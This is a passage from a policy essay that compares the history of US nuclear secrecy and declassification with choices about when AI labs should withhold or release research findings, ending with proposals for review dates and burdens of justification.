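The Smyth Report did not settle what to do with the thousands of secret documents left over from the war. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy. Tolman's committee included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, as well as Urey and other senior scientists from the project. It submitted its first report on November 17.

The committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could make the country safer in the long run. It thought there were probably good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would "weaken us disastrously" after perhaps twenty. This is an early example of weighing a danger that falls with time against a loss that grows. The committee estimated neither, and left others to judge how likely war was.

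The committee's reasons for releasing information included the progress of science, benefits to industry, and the likelihood that others already knew the information or could easily find it. Its reasons against included damage to military security, to the country's position in international talks, and to the country's patents. The committee expected the importance of each reason to change as general knowledge grew and the international situation shifted.

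The committee then divided the project's work into subjects and put each topic in one of three classes. The physicist John Manley, who later helped run the system, gave examples of each in 1950:

| Class | Examples | When to release |
|---|---|---|
| I | Most instruments, medical research, elementary theory of chain reactions | At once |
| II | Some nuclear measurements, theory of the plants that made bomb fuel | When the risk of war is low enough |
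| III | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures, key technical achievements | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

None of the classes had a release date. Class II amounted to a review that depended on a political forecast. Class III was to be released once the threat of atomic war had fallen, but no one could say exactly when that had happened. Manley wrote that even in 1950 it was unclear who was supposed to decide.

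Truman approved the policy, and the Manhattan Project issued its first declassification guides at the end of March 1946. Reviewers received only the guides for their own fields, because the whole set would have given an overall picture of the project. A laboratory director and a scientist in the same field checked each document against the guide, and a central office made the final decision.

The reviewers soon met cases that the guides could not settle. Manley asked what to do if scientists had known a nuclear quantity to within ten percent before the project and the project had measured it to within two percent. He also wondered whether compiling published facts could make them more dangerous, but thought a reasonably active rival would compile them himself.

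By the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified only about 500 documents, which many outside scientists considered insignificant, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account by the Energy Department's information office, OSTI. In August four senior reviewers, including Manley, had told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had not worked on the bomb, were already rediscovering some of those facts in seminars they held to reconstruct the science behind the Smyth Report, according to a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly. They submitted a book in 1946, but security concerns delayed its publication until 1948, and officials persuaded them to leave out one sensitive topic.

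### Secret by statute

Congress took a different approach from the committee in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created Restricted Data, a category covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel to generate power. Information that fit this definition was secret from the moment it was created, and it stayed secret unless the AEC's five commissioners decided that publishing it would not harm the country's defence and security.

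The act set no date for releasing secrets and no deadline for reviewing them. The standard for release was also hard to meet, because almost any technical fact might give some help to a rival. The AEC's second director of classification found it difficult to conclude that releasing a given item would do no harm at all.

The act's one condition for release barred the United States from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Congress never did so, and it rewrote the law in 1954 because American industry and allied governments wanted the information. If a release condition depends on a political settlement, secrecy can last until the holder no longer wants it.

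The AEC nevertheless found faster ways to release basic science. In 1948 it began to list research fields unlikely to produce secrets, and let laboratory directors publish work in those fields without central review. About 60 percent of the 1,250 papers it released in 1949 came out this way. The AEC avoided much of the page-by-page reading that later slowed automatic declassification by sorting whole subjects in advance.

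### Reactors opened, centrifuges closed

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share the peaceful uses of atomic energy, a programme known as Atoms for Peace. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let the AEC declassify Restricted Data if publication involved no "undue risk". This test allowed some risk, which the old one had not.

From April 1955 to February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports for the AEC that might help companies build reactors. They declassified 10,916 and lowered the secrecy level of another 8,574. In 1957 a second team declassified 9,076 of 18,677 reports. The AEC released so much that, by the Energy Department's later estimate, all information on civilian nuclear power was public by 1959.

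In January 1960 the AEC made public nearly all the technology for separating and handling plutonium because the power industry needed it, although the same technology could still supply plutonium for weapons. *Security Classification of Information* ranks the release of methods for processing used reactor fuel among the releases most valuable to countries seeking a bomb. Gordin thinks Atoms for Peace, which was partly meant to discourage other countries from starting weapons programmes, had the opposite effect.

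The AEC released reactor data mainly because the losses from secrecy had grown. Suppose publishing a secret would always do 100 units of harm, and the holder discounts future losses at 24 percent a year. If secrecy causes 1 unit of loss a month, keeping the secret forever causes a discounted loss of 50, so the holder should never publish. If a new industry raises the monthly loss to 3, the discounted total is 150, and the holder should publish at once. A holder who watches only for falling danger would miss this change, because publishing would still do 100 units of harm.

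A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The United States tried the method during the war but set it aside because of technical problems. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, a private research group that publishes declassified documents, Soviet engineers solved these problems with help from German prisoners of war. The AEC learned the details in 1957 from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had returned home after working on the Soviet project.

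The AEC had already declassified some of its own centrifuge research, but it now tightened its controls because the machines might let a country make bomb fuel in a plant small enough to hide. Union Carbide, a contractor, warned that building a small secret plant would not generally be "too difficult" (National Security Archive, 2012). American officials had already blocked Brazil from buying West German centrifuges in 1954, as Burr recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*.

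American secrecy would have achieved little while West German and Dutch engineers worked on gas centrifuges openly. An Atomic Energy Commission paper, *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960), considered several responses, including declassifying the American programme. Later that year, the United States instead persuaded its allies to make their centrifuge work secret. The negotiations leaked, and The New York Times ran a front-page story that October. The National Security Archive (2015) notes that the press coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

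The allies later relaxed the rules when they wanted to sell enriched uranium to power companies. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands moved some of the technology to a lower level of protection in 1974, and the United States did the same in 1978 to reduce the cost of a new plant. The Energy Department lowered the protection further in 1985 and 1997 but kept part of the technology secret.

Centrifuge research is a good example of work that became more dangerous to release over time. In 1945 the centrifuge was a failed method of enriching uranium, and little about it needed to be secret. Fifteen years later it threatened to remove the main obstacle to making a bomb, the size and expense of the fuel plants. An automatic release after ten years would have published early centrifuge research just as it was becoming useful.

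### What outsiders could work out

In 1964 the government laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how much protection the secrecy of bomb design provided. It asked three physicists with recent doctorates and little or no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967. The "Nth country" was whichever country might be next to get the bomb.

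With three person-years of work, the participants produced a "credible" bomb design, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). If built, the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. They used only public sources, but their own work was secret from the moment they wrote it down. When the Energy Department released part of the final report in 1995, it blacked out many passages, including a list of the unclassified publications they had used. Officials apparently thought the selection of sources was sensitive even though each source was public. This is the composition problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe in AI research.

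The experiment shows that by the mid-1960s design secrecy delayed a capable newcomer by perhaps a few years of skilled work. The participants had an advantage over the first designers because they knew that bombs worked. But they only had to produce a design, without obtaining plutonium, building anything or finding the mistakes that only a test reveals. The experiment therefore measured the easier part of the task, and its result fits the Soviet case, in which fuel caused the long delays.

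The Progressive case of 1979, which the US government eventually dropped, concerned a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. By then the secret was more than 25 years old, and the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs, so the governments best able to use the information already had it. The US government's remaining argument was that publication could help countries that did not have it. That concern was reasonable, but it would never expire.

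The case also exposed a mistake in the government's own files. From 1971 to 1978 the AEC and its successors reviewed about 2.8 million old documents and declassified more than half. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or about one document per person per minute in an eight-hour day. In May 1978 a visitor to the laboratory's public library found a report there containing secret weapon design information. A year later the same visitor found another while searching on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union for documents that might be relevant to the Progressive lawsuit.

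Congress's auditors reported that reviewers had wrongly declassified 6 percent of the documents they released at Los Alamos in 1973. At that rate, the early-1973 review alone would have wrongly declassified about 14,000 documents. The Energy Department put the error rate for the whole programme at 1 to 3 percent. It decided to treat everything the programme had declassified as secret again until someone could check it. The department could take the reports off the library shelves, but visitors may already have read them.

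### The reviews of the 1990s

On December 7, 1993, after the end of the Cold War, the secretary of energy announced what the Energy Department called the largest declassification in its history, as part of an "Openness Initiative". Further releases followed in 1994, 1996 and 1997. The department was responding to President Clinton's call for more open government and, presumably, to the smaller threat from Moscow.

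In 1995 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended strict security around a few sharply defined areas and less or none around the rest. It wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who argue for secrecy, which would have reversed the presumption in the 1946 act. The department also began a "Fundamental Review" with about 50 experts in seven groups. Officials described it as the first major review of nuclear secrecy policy since Tolman's.

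The final report came out in October 1997. It recommended ending the rule that nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created, so that the secretary of energy would have to designate each secret. It also identified 137 topics that needed stronger protection. The reviewers concluded that secrecy could delay a country's first nuclear weapon but not prevent it. They also warned that technology obsolete by American standards could still help terrorists and new nuclear states.

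That warning explains why a nuclear secret's age is a poor guide to its danger, which also depends on who might use it. In 1949 the main rival was the Soviet Union, which soon had no use for American designs from 1945. By the 1990s officials worried about much weaker groups, for whom a 1945 design would be a great advance.

The Openness Initiative released many topics from existing guides, but Congress did not adopt the proposed change to the law. In 1998 Congress required the page-by-page searches that slowed automatic declassification. Energy Department staff then checked 948,000 pages that other agencies had already released and found nuclear secrets on 14,890 of them (about 1.6 percent). The department had published a yearly list of everything it had declassified since 1946. The January 2001 edition was the last available to the public when *Security Classification of Information* was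 written about a year later.

### Ideas, materials and dates

In the mid-1990s the department estimated how much atomic energy information it had declassified in each field:

| Field | Share declassified | By | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | All | 1953 | 8 |
| Civilian nuclear power | All | 1959 | 14 |
| Uranium enrichment | About half | 1989 | 44 |
| Weapon technology | About half | 1993 | 48 |

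One reading of these figures is that nuclear secrets do lose their value, and quickly when they concern facts about nature. Any competent physicist could measure those facts, and the senior reviewers of 1946 doubted that it was worth keeping them secret for even a year or two. On this reading, a time limit of five or ten years would have suited most of the wartime science.

The other reading is that knowledge of how to produce bomb fuel stayed dangerous for decades because the real barrier was materials, not ideas. The figures for enrichment support this, as does the Soviet programme's long search for uranium. Gordin goes further, arguing that governments should control uranium because controlling information does not work.

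The table alone can't settle the question, because it records when officials released information, not when the information became safe. The AEC opened reactor technology to serve industry, and officials may have kept some enrichment work secret out of habit. But the centrifuge case suggests that the second reading is right about production knowledge and that Gordin's conclusion is too broad. Materials are a barrier only while they are hard to make, so keeping a better production method like the centrifuge secret helped to control them. Secrecy about bomb design did much less once outsiders could work out a design themselves, as the Livermore experiment showed.

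The readings apply to different kinds of information, so one expiry date for all nuclear secrets would have been wrong for most of them. A ten-year limit would have kept some basic science secret longer than the AEC did and released centrifuge research too early. Tolman's committee used a better method, which was to sort information by subject. The main defect of its system was that Class III had no expiry date or scheduled review, so decades could pass before anyone had to justify keeping a topic secret.

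### Which AI findings resemble which

The results of AI research differ in the same way, depending on what else someone needs in order to use them.

Among AI findings, general insights about how models learn are the most like basic physics. Many skilled people are looking for them, and a laboratory can often confirm one by experiment once it knows where to look. Secrecy probably delays others by months or a few years, so a fixed release date makes sense. Announcing that a new capability exists has an even closer nuclear parallel, because it removes the doubt that makes rivals hesitate, as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

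A method that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a dangerous model is more like the centrifuge. If Mark and Scher are right to compare chips to fissile material, such a method lowers the barrier that keeps most groups out. Suppose only five companies have enough chips to build a certain model, and a new method cuts the requirement to a tenth. Those five would learn little from its publication if they were close to finding it themselves, but dozens of others could become able to build the model. A laboratory could therefore share the method with its main rivals, if they agreed to protect it, long before it was safe to publish.

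The comparison with nuclear secrets is limited because chips get cheaper every year, whereas uranium ore did not get easier to enrich by itself between 1945 and 1960. The barrier around AI models is therefore eroding even if every laboratory keeps its methods secret, and keeping a training method secret delays others for less time than keeping an enrichment method secret did. Rediscovery is also faster because far more people work on training methods than ever worked on centrifuges. So the nuclear record doesn't justify keeping AI training methods secret for forty years, but it does justify asking at each review whether the groups that still lack a method would be able to use it.

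AI findings about biology fall between the two. If using a result requires a well-equipped laboratory and rare materials, secrecy may remain useful for years after specialists have worked out the idea, because the people who still cannot use the result lack both. If the materials are easy to buy, ignorance of the idea is the last barrier, and a release date would only set the day that barrier is removed. Tolman's third class, which sets a condition for release but no date, suits such findings better, provided that someone has to review them on a fixed schedule.

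Flaws in software and encryption have no good nuclear parallel, because defenders can fix them. No discovery in physics could have made cities safe from atomic bombs, so the AEC had no fix to wait for before releasing its secrets.

Model weights are most like the bomb fuel itself. Groves could count his uranium to see whether any was missing, but a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

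## Why secrets outlast the reasons for them

Nuclear topics in Tolman's third class could stay secret for decades without anyone having to explain why. Critics think officials keep information that is much less dangerous secret for just as long. They call this overclassification, which means keeping information secret when it doesn't meet the official standard for secrecy, or no longer does.

Nobody knows how common overclassification is, partly because people mean different things by the word. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010 without defining it. Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, describes a larger problem, in which many documents technically meet the standard for classification but need not be secret. An inspector checking whether officials followed the rules would not count those documents as overclassified,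 though a critic would.

### What reviewers have counted

In 1997 the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to study government secrecy, concluded that officials classified more than national security required. The commission's *Rethinking Classification* gives no measured rate of overclassification, and the commissioners thought calculating a precise one might be futile. They relied on what they had seen. One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a visiting day for employees' families because the person who signed it worked under cover, although leaving out the name would have solved the problem. When the commission's staff asked why certain slides were secret, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

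ISOO, the office that supervises classification, inspects agencies for errors in their classified documents. In fiscal year 2024, the latest with official figures, it reviewed 161 documents at five agencies and found errors in 34 percent of them, most often a missing list of sources. This error rate is a poor measure of overclassification, because a document can be marked correctly or incorrectly whether or not it needs to be secret. The sample was also small, and four of the five agencies mainly used information that other agencies had classified.

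Reversal rates come closer to the question. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular document, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and then appeal to the interagency panel that also rules on exemptions from automatic declassification. Goitein and Shapiro (2011), in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, collected the results:

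| Stage | Period | Pages released in whole or in part |
|---|---|---|
| First request to the agency | Fiscal years 1996–2010 | 92% |
| Appeal within the agency | Fiscal year 2010 | 61% |
| Appeal to the interagency panel | Fiscal year 2010 | 68% |
| Appeal to the interagency panel | Fiscal year 2024 | 91% |

The last row comes from ISOO's figures. The panel decided 14 appeals that year, covering 33 documents. It released 20 in full and 6 in part, and kept 7 secret.

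These percentages exaggerate the problem in two ways. A page counts as released in part even if the agency blacks out most of it, and in 2024 the panel released only 32 percent of the pages in full. People also tend to request documents that they expect to be harmless or important, often old ones. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers brings most of the appeals, so the sample reflects their interests and skill.

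But the appeal figures do suggest that an agency should not have the final say over releasing its own secrets. A page reaches the panel when the agency has refused to release it or missed a deadline for answering, yet the panel, drawn largely from agencies that keep secrets, has released at least part of most pages it reviewed. This may be partly because some pages became harmless while they waited. Two of the appeals decided in 2024 had case numbers from 2014 and 2015. The panel closed or decided 58 appeals in 2024 and received 34 new ones. At that pace it would need about fifty years to clear its queue of roughly 1,200.

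### Where "50 to 90 percent" comes from

Goitein told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that insiders had estimated that 50 to 90 percent of classified information could safely be made public (*Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, 2023). This range is often cited in debates about secrecy, but none of the estimates behind it comes from a random sample of documents.

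| Share that need not be secret | Who gave it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Carol Haave, a Pentagon official, 2004 | An answer to lawmakers who pressed for a number |
| 75% | Thomas Kean, chairman of the 9/11 Commission | The files he read for that inquiry |
| About 90% | Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | A preliminary proposal for a narrower system |
| 90% | Rodney McDaniel, a senior White House official under Reagan | His experience in government |

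Haave's exact words, according to The Washington Times (2004), were "How about if I say 50-50?" Kean read mostly intelligence on al-Qaeda, which may not resemble the rest of the government's secrets. In 2016 testimony to Congress, published by Unredacted, Thomas Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, said McDaniel's figure was especially accurate for historical records. He based this on millions of pages his organisation obtained, but these were pages the government had agreed to release.

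People who supervise the system gave much lower figures. For more than a decade before the Moynihan Commission reported, ISOO estimated that officials had needlessly classified between 1 and 10 percent of documents. In 1995 the Defense Department's inspector general judged the department's classification process "fundamentally sound". Both offices had an incentive to think well of the system, while campaigners have the opposite incentive.

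Some advocates have also applied the reversal rate to all classification decisions. In *Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy*, Amey suggested that the 50 percent of challenged decisions that were overturned might roughly indicate how much the government classifies needlessly overall. But challenged decisions are probably more likely to be wrong than the rest. The evidence supports the claim that overclassification is common, but not any particular percentage.

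### Who pays for excess secrecy

Suppose an official thinks that releasing a report has a 1 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and that keeping it secret would do 30 units of harm to other people. The expected harm from release is 10 units, so the official ought to release it. But the official would be blamed for any harm from release and would bear none of the harm from secrecy, so classifying the report is safer for the official. This is true even if the chance of harm from release is one in a million, because the official still loses nothing by keeping the report secret.

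In 1956, a Defense Department committee found that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate who let something sensitive out but rarely criticised one who protected too much. The current executive order on classification allows agencies to punish officials who negligently classify too much, but Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the power to classify for doing so. Officials can also benefit from secrecy. A general once told an expert on government secrecy that he read only documents marked "Top Secret", so an author who wanted his attention had a reason to mark documents that way.

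The cost of review then keeps the secret in place. Unredacted's *The Menace of Overclassification* (2014) reports that spending on declassification was less than half of one percent of spending on classification. President Obama ordered agencies to clear 400 million pages of old records by the end of 2013, but the public had received only 22 percent of them. Blanton told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he asked the George W. Bush library for records of one meeting between the president and outside experts, none of whom had a security clearance. The library found 1,600 classified pages and said it would take 12 years just to get them into the queue for review.

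In fiscal year 2010 officials made more than 76 million secrecy decisions that repeated or followed earlier ones, about 340 for each original decision. Even if the original decision was too cautious or its reason has expired, the copies stay secret until someone reviews them separately. The missing source lists that ISOO found make that review harder, because a reviewer who can't trace a document to its source can't easily tell whether the source is still secret.

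People with clearances are well placed to notice classification mistakes, but they rarely challenge them. In fiscal year 2010 they brought 722 formal challenges, and 16 percent succeeded at least partly. Goitein and Shapiro calculated that, even if only a tenth of that year's classification decisions were wrong, insiders challenged about one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. Some did not know they could bring a challenge, and others would have had to bring it to the person who made the decision.

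Goitein and Shapiro propose that officials explain each decision on a short electronic form, that inspectors audit a sample, and that people who successfully challenge a decision receive a small cash award. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011) supports a trial but questions whether written explanations would lead officials to classify less. The Moynihan Commission's evidence gives some reason for doubt. President Clinton's order had required officials to state on each document why it was secret, but they could comply by citing one of the order's categories, as automatically as they had stamped the page.

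### The case that openness does harm

Dallas Boyd, an analyst, argued in 2011 that the greater danger came from publishing too much. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, he collected many past disclosures by scientists, journalists and others that he considered irresponsible, and he thought the open literature held plenty that terrorists could use. He wanted people to hold back out of civic duty and the public to shame those who didn't, without new laws against publication. He thought the need to influence scientists was "particularly acute".

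Boyd conceded that the greatest obstacle was "the unresolved question of its harmfulness". A disclosure can be irresponsible without being harmful. Showing that an article helped a terrorist requires knowing what he read and what he would have done without the article. Intelligence agencies may sometimes know this but be unable to disclose it, so the public record probably understates the harm.

The harm from secrecy is nearly as hard to prove. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had failed to share information before the attacks, such as the CIA's knowledge that one of the hijackers had entered the United States. It blamed this partly on excessive secrecy, but no one can show that sharing the information would have stopped the attacks.

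At least one famous official prediction of harm held up poorly. In 1971 Erwin Griswold, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, asked the court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He later wrote that publication had carried little if any risk, and that officials who classified documents worried mainly about embarrassment. One case can't show how often such predictions fail, but it shows why outsiders should ask for the reasoning behind them.

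Neither side can usually prove its case, so the result often depends on which side has the burden of proof. A secret stays secret if outsiders must prove it is harmless, but if the holder must prove that release would do damage, even some dangerous secrets will come out.

### Whether AI companies feel a stronger pull

An AI company that withholds a finding has the same incentive as an official to keep it secret. The company would take much of the blame if criminals used something it had published, while the losses from silence fall mostly on defenders and other researchers. Secrecy can also make the company money. In the earlier example, a finding's danger halves every year, falling from 100 to about 3 in five years. By then, an official would have little reason to keep the finding secret except the bother of reviewing it. A company whose rivals still lacked the finding could go on profiting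 from it, and would have a reason to keep calling it hazardous.

The law makes it easy for secrets to outlast the reasons for them. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examines bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025. The bills would have made developers of the most advanced models publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, but let them black out trade secrets. Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and gains commercially from doing so, including a safety-testing procedure, knowledge of what doesn't work, or the fact that the company is pursuing a certain capability.

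A company had to describe and justify its redactions as far as it could without revealing the secret, but the bills did not specify how strong the justification had to be. Outside California, state officials could ask for the full text but did not have to, and the bills did not say what they could do with it. Illinois and Michigan would also have required yearly audits, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to judge trade secret claims. He therefore expected companies to black out passages that might not be trade secrets, since courts usually settle such questions only when someone sues.

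Hattingh proposes barring companies from using trade secrecy to hide what the public needs to know about catastrophic risks, and letting state attorneys general contest redactions. American rules on hazardous chemicals already allow similar challenges. His proposal would still let companies redact passages for public safety or national security, as it should. But a company that could no longer hide a testing method as a trade secret could call it dangerous instead, so reviewers would have to check claims of hazard as carefully as claims of commercial value.

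Safety results are the most difficult case. Suppose a company finds that a simple trick defeats its model's safeguards. Publishing the trick would help attackers and embarrass the company, so the company has both a legitimate and a selfish reason to keep it secret. Governments have the same problem. The executive order forbids officials from using classification to prevent embarrassment, but Goitein and Shapiro note that the ban depends on the official's motive, which is almost impossible to prove. Officials rarely state such a motive, but in a 1947 memo an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to keep documents on radiation experiments with human subjects secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

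Companies also have reasons to publish that officials lack. Discoveries attract customers, investors and researchers, and a company that finds a flaw in someone else's software gets credit for reporting it. These incentives probably make companies selective about what they publish. The Reagan administration was similarly selective in the 1980s, when it wanted Congress to approve military aid to El Salvador. It released parts of a CIA report in which Salvadoran officers promised to punish human rights offenders, and classified the conclusion that their government was incapable of a real crackdown on death squads. An AI company would be most tempted to withhold training methods that rivals want and test results that make its own products look unsafe.

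No one has measured how often AI companies give false reasons for withholding findings. Hattingh identifies a loophole and a motive but doesn't estimate a rate, and the estimates for government secrecy can't substitute for one.

### Who should justify an extension

The evidence supports requiring whoever wants more secrecy to justify it. The holder knows the finding and why it might be dangerous, while outsiders may not know that it exists. The holder also loses the least from continued secrecy, so a requirement to justify it, like the one US agencies face at 25 years, adds some of the missing pressure to release the finding.

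To keep a finding secret, the holder should only have to say who could use it, what they could do with it, what has changed since the last decision, and what event would make release safe. Requiring proof that harm would follow would, because of Boyd's difficulty, force the release of findings that are probably dangerous. A company that can't name an event that would make release safe may still have a good case for secrecy, for example with a biological finding that nobody can defend against. It should then have to make the case again at each review, since the danger may change for reasons nobody foresaw.

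A company should have to declare what it gains from secrecy. If it says a training method is too dangerous to publish, a reviewer can ask whether it has offered the method in confidence to competitors that could protect it, or to a government testing centre. A refusal to share it wouldn't prove bad faith, since each extra holder could leak the method, but it would be a reason to ask more questions.

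Someone other than the holder has to judge whether a secret should still be kept, and outsiders have little effect unless they have the power to decide. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) recommends releasing seventeen interview transcripts from the 9/11 Commission and a 7,000-word summary of intelligence given to the president. These were still secret more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes, and the board can only advise on their release.

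The appeals panel can order a release, but its long queue shows that reviewers need deadlines too. If the holder misses its deadline, the decision should pass to the reviewer. If the reviewer also misses its deadline, most findings should be published by default, because otherwise delay would again keep them secret. Findings that could cause mass casualties should instead go to a second reviewer, because a missed deadline is a poor reason to publish them.

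Reviewers' decisions also need to be applied to every copy of the information. In August 2026 ISOO said it would require agencies to confirm that they had updated their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings. An AI laboratory with a register of its withheld findings could do this more simply by having every internal document about a finding refer to its entry in the register, so that a single decision would release all those documents.

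This burden would be easier to place on companies now than later. US courts treat trade secrets as property, and a company may be able to challenge a law that makes it publish them if it had a reasonable expectation of secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not publish data that a pesticide maker submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but could publish data submitted after a new law withdrew the promise. Hattingh warns that the first AI laws could create a similar expectation by leaving trade secrets untouched. If a law set review dates from the start, companies would have a weaker claim that they had counted on permanent secrecy.

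## Rules for delay and release in AI research

Without a law that sets review dates, AI organisations have written their own rules for withholding research, and few of those rules have included a time limit.

### What organisations have tried

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, stopped publishing most of its results. Under the policy, which MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls "nondisclosed-by-default", a result stayed inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release it. Nate Soares, the executive director, wanted long delays because he thought that MIRI's theories might help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI, and that it was very hard to know what an idea might lead to five or ten years later. He also thought secrecy helped people think. Researchers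 at closed retreats said their ideas came more freely because they no longer had to judge whether an idea was dangerous before mentioning it to a colleague.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get outside criticism, and he recognised that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely someone else was to waste effort making the same discovery. But MIRI set no date for reviewing withheld results. At the end of 2020 it reported that this line of research had largely failed, and its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* described a turn towards policy and public outreach. The end of the programme would have been a natural time to reconsider the withheld work, since a record of dead ends can save others time, but the 2018 policy didn't require it.

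According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's move to secrecy was useful, if only because it would produce data on the effects of such a policy. But outsiders could learn little from it without knowing how much MIRI had withheld.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had a review date. When OpenAI announced the text generator in February 2019, it released only the smallest version and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It did so in August, publishing a follow-up report and releasing a larger version, but it set no release date for the full model. Two students at Brown University published a replica of the full model that same month, so anyone could download a similar model for more than two months before OpenAI released the original in November.

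Conjecture, a London AI company, published its internal policy on hazardous information in 2022. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues write in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that staff learn only what they need for their work. Secret information goes to named people, private information to a defined group, and public information to everyone. The levels do not specify how long information stays restricted.

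Restricting a secret to a few people helps to keep it. Wasil and colleagues suppose that each employee has a 99.5 percent chance of not leaking a secret. The chance of a leak is then 92 percent if 500 people know it, 39 percent if 100 do, and about 5 percent if ten do. (For 100 people they give 60 percent, which is the chance that the secret survives.) But a secret that only ten people know is also easy to forget, and if all ten leave the company, nobody remains to ask whether it is still dangerous.

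In 2023 OpenAI left the size, hardware and training method of GPT-4 out of its report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI gave no date for reconsidering, and because it gave both reasons together, outsiders couldn't tell which details it might release once the danger had passed.

Google DeepMind is the only one of these organisations reported to have used a fixed limit. According to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had placed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals for publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes six months as the longest that some papers had to wait, and adds that the company blocked others altogether, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad. The scientists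 who spoke to the newspaper said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

A fixed release date suits a commercial embargo because a lead over competitors wears off without anyone having to fix anything. Nobody has published a list of the delayed papers, so outsiders can't check whether they came out after six months. Companies may also be delaying safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees of AI companies who describe lengthy embargoes on it, partly for public relations.

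### Two proposals for dated withholding

In 2023 Wasil and colleagues proposed a procedure they call responsive release. Researchers who make a possibly dangerous discovery write a full paper, put a verifiable date on it and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a short statement of why they are not publishing. When another team publishes the same finding or a sufficiently similar one, the first team publishes its own paper and the statement. If nobody does so within a set time, the first team may publish.

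The dated copy is meant to protect the researchers' credit for the discovery. Robert Hooke protected his credit for the law of springs in the 1670s by publishing it as an anagram and revealing the sentence later. Wasil and colleagues concede that the protection is partial, because journalists and other scientists will probably divide the credit between two papers that appear together. They add that someone must judge whether a rival's paper is similar enough, and that the procedure may delay results that would make AI safer. They would let researchers apply for an exemption for such results.

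In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a more public procedure. A committee that includes a safety reviewer from outside the study must approve each restriction. Its members complete a form covering who could misuse the material, how much harm is likely, whether a partial release would be enough, what level of restriction applies, and a date or condition for reviewing the decision. The committee has a reason to refuse the restriction if the form is incomplete. A public log records the type of material withheld, the next review date and the committee members' names. Outsiders can appeal, and at least half of the members who hear an appeal must be new.

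| | Wasil and colleagues | Navaie |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | Nothing until release | A log entry for each restriction |
| Who decides | The laboratory | A committee with an independent member |
| What prompts a decision | A similar publication, or a set time | A review date or condition |
| Who can object | The laboratory's own researchers | Anyone |
| If nobody acts | The finding stays secret | The finding stays secret |

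Neither proposal contains a sunset clause. Wasil and colleagues let the researchers choose whether to publish when the set time ends. Navaie calls one level of restriction "time-locked release", but it allows release only after someone decides that the risks have fallen or that protections exist. An outsider can challenge a restriction that continues past its review date, but this puts the burden on the person who knows least about the finding.

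Nobody has tried either procedure. Navaie tested a scoring system for the wider set of research standards on eight papers. Two people both scored three of those papers and mostly agreed, which suggests that people can apply the scores consistently. The test did not measure how well the committees would judge hazards.

### A rule built from parts

Both proposals can supply parts of a stronger rule, under which a finding is released on schedule unless its holder successfully argues for delay.

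The holder would first write down the reason for secrecy, using Navaie's form and adding a statement of what the holder gains from silence. One page is enough. The main benefit comes later, when a reviewer can compare the holder's predictions with what happened.

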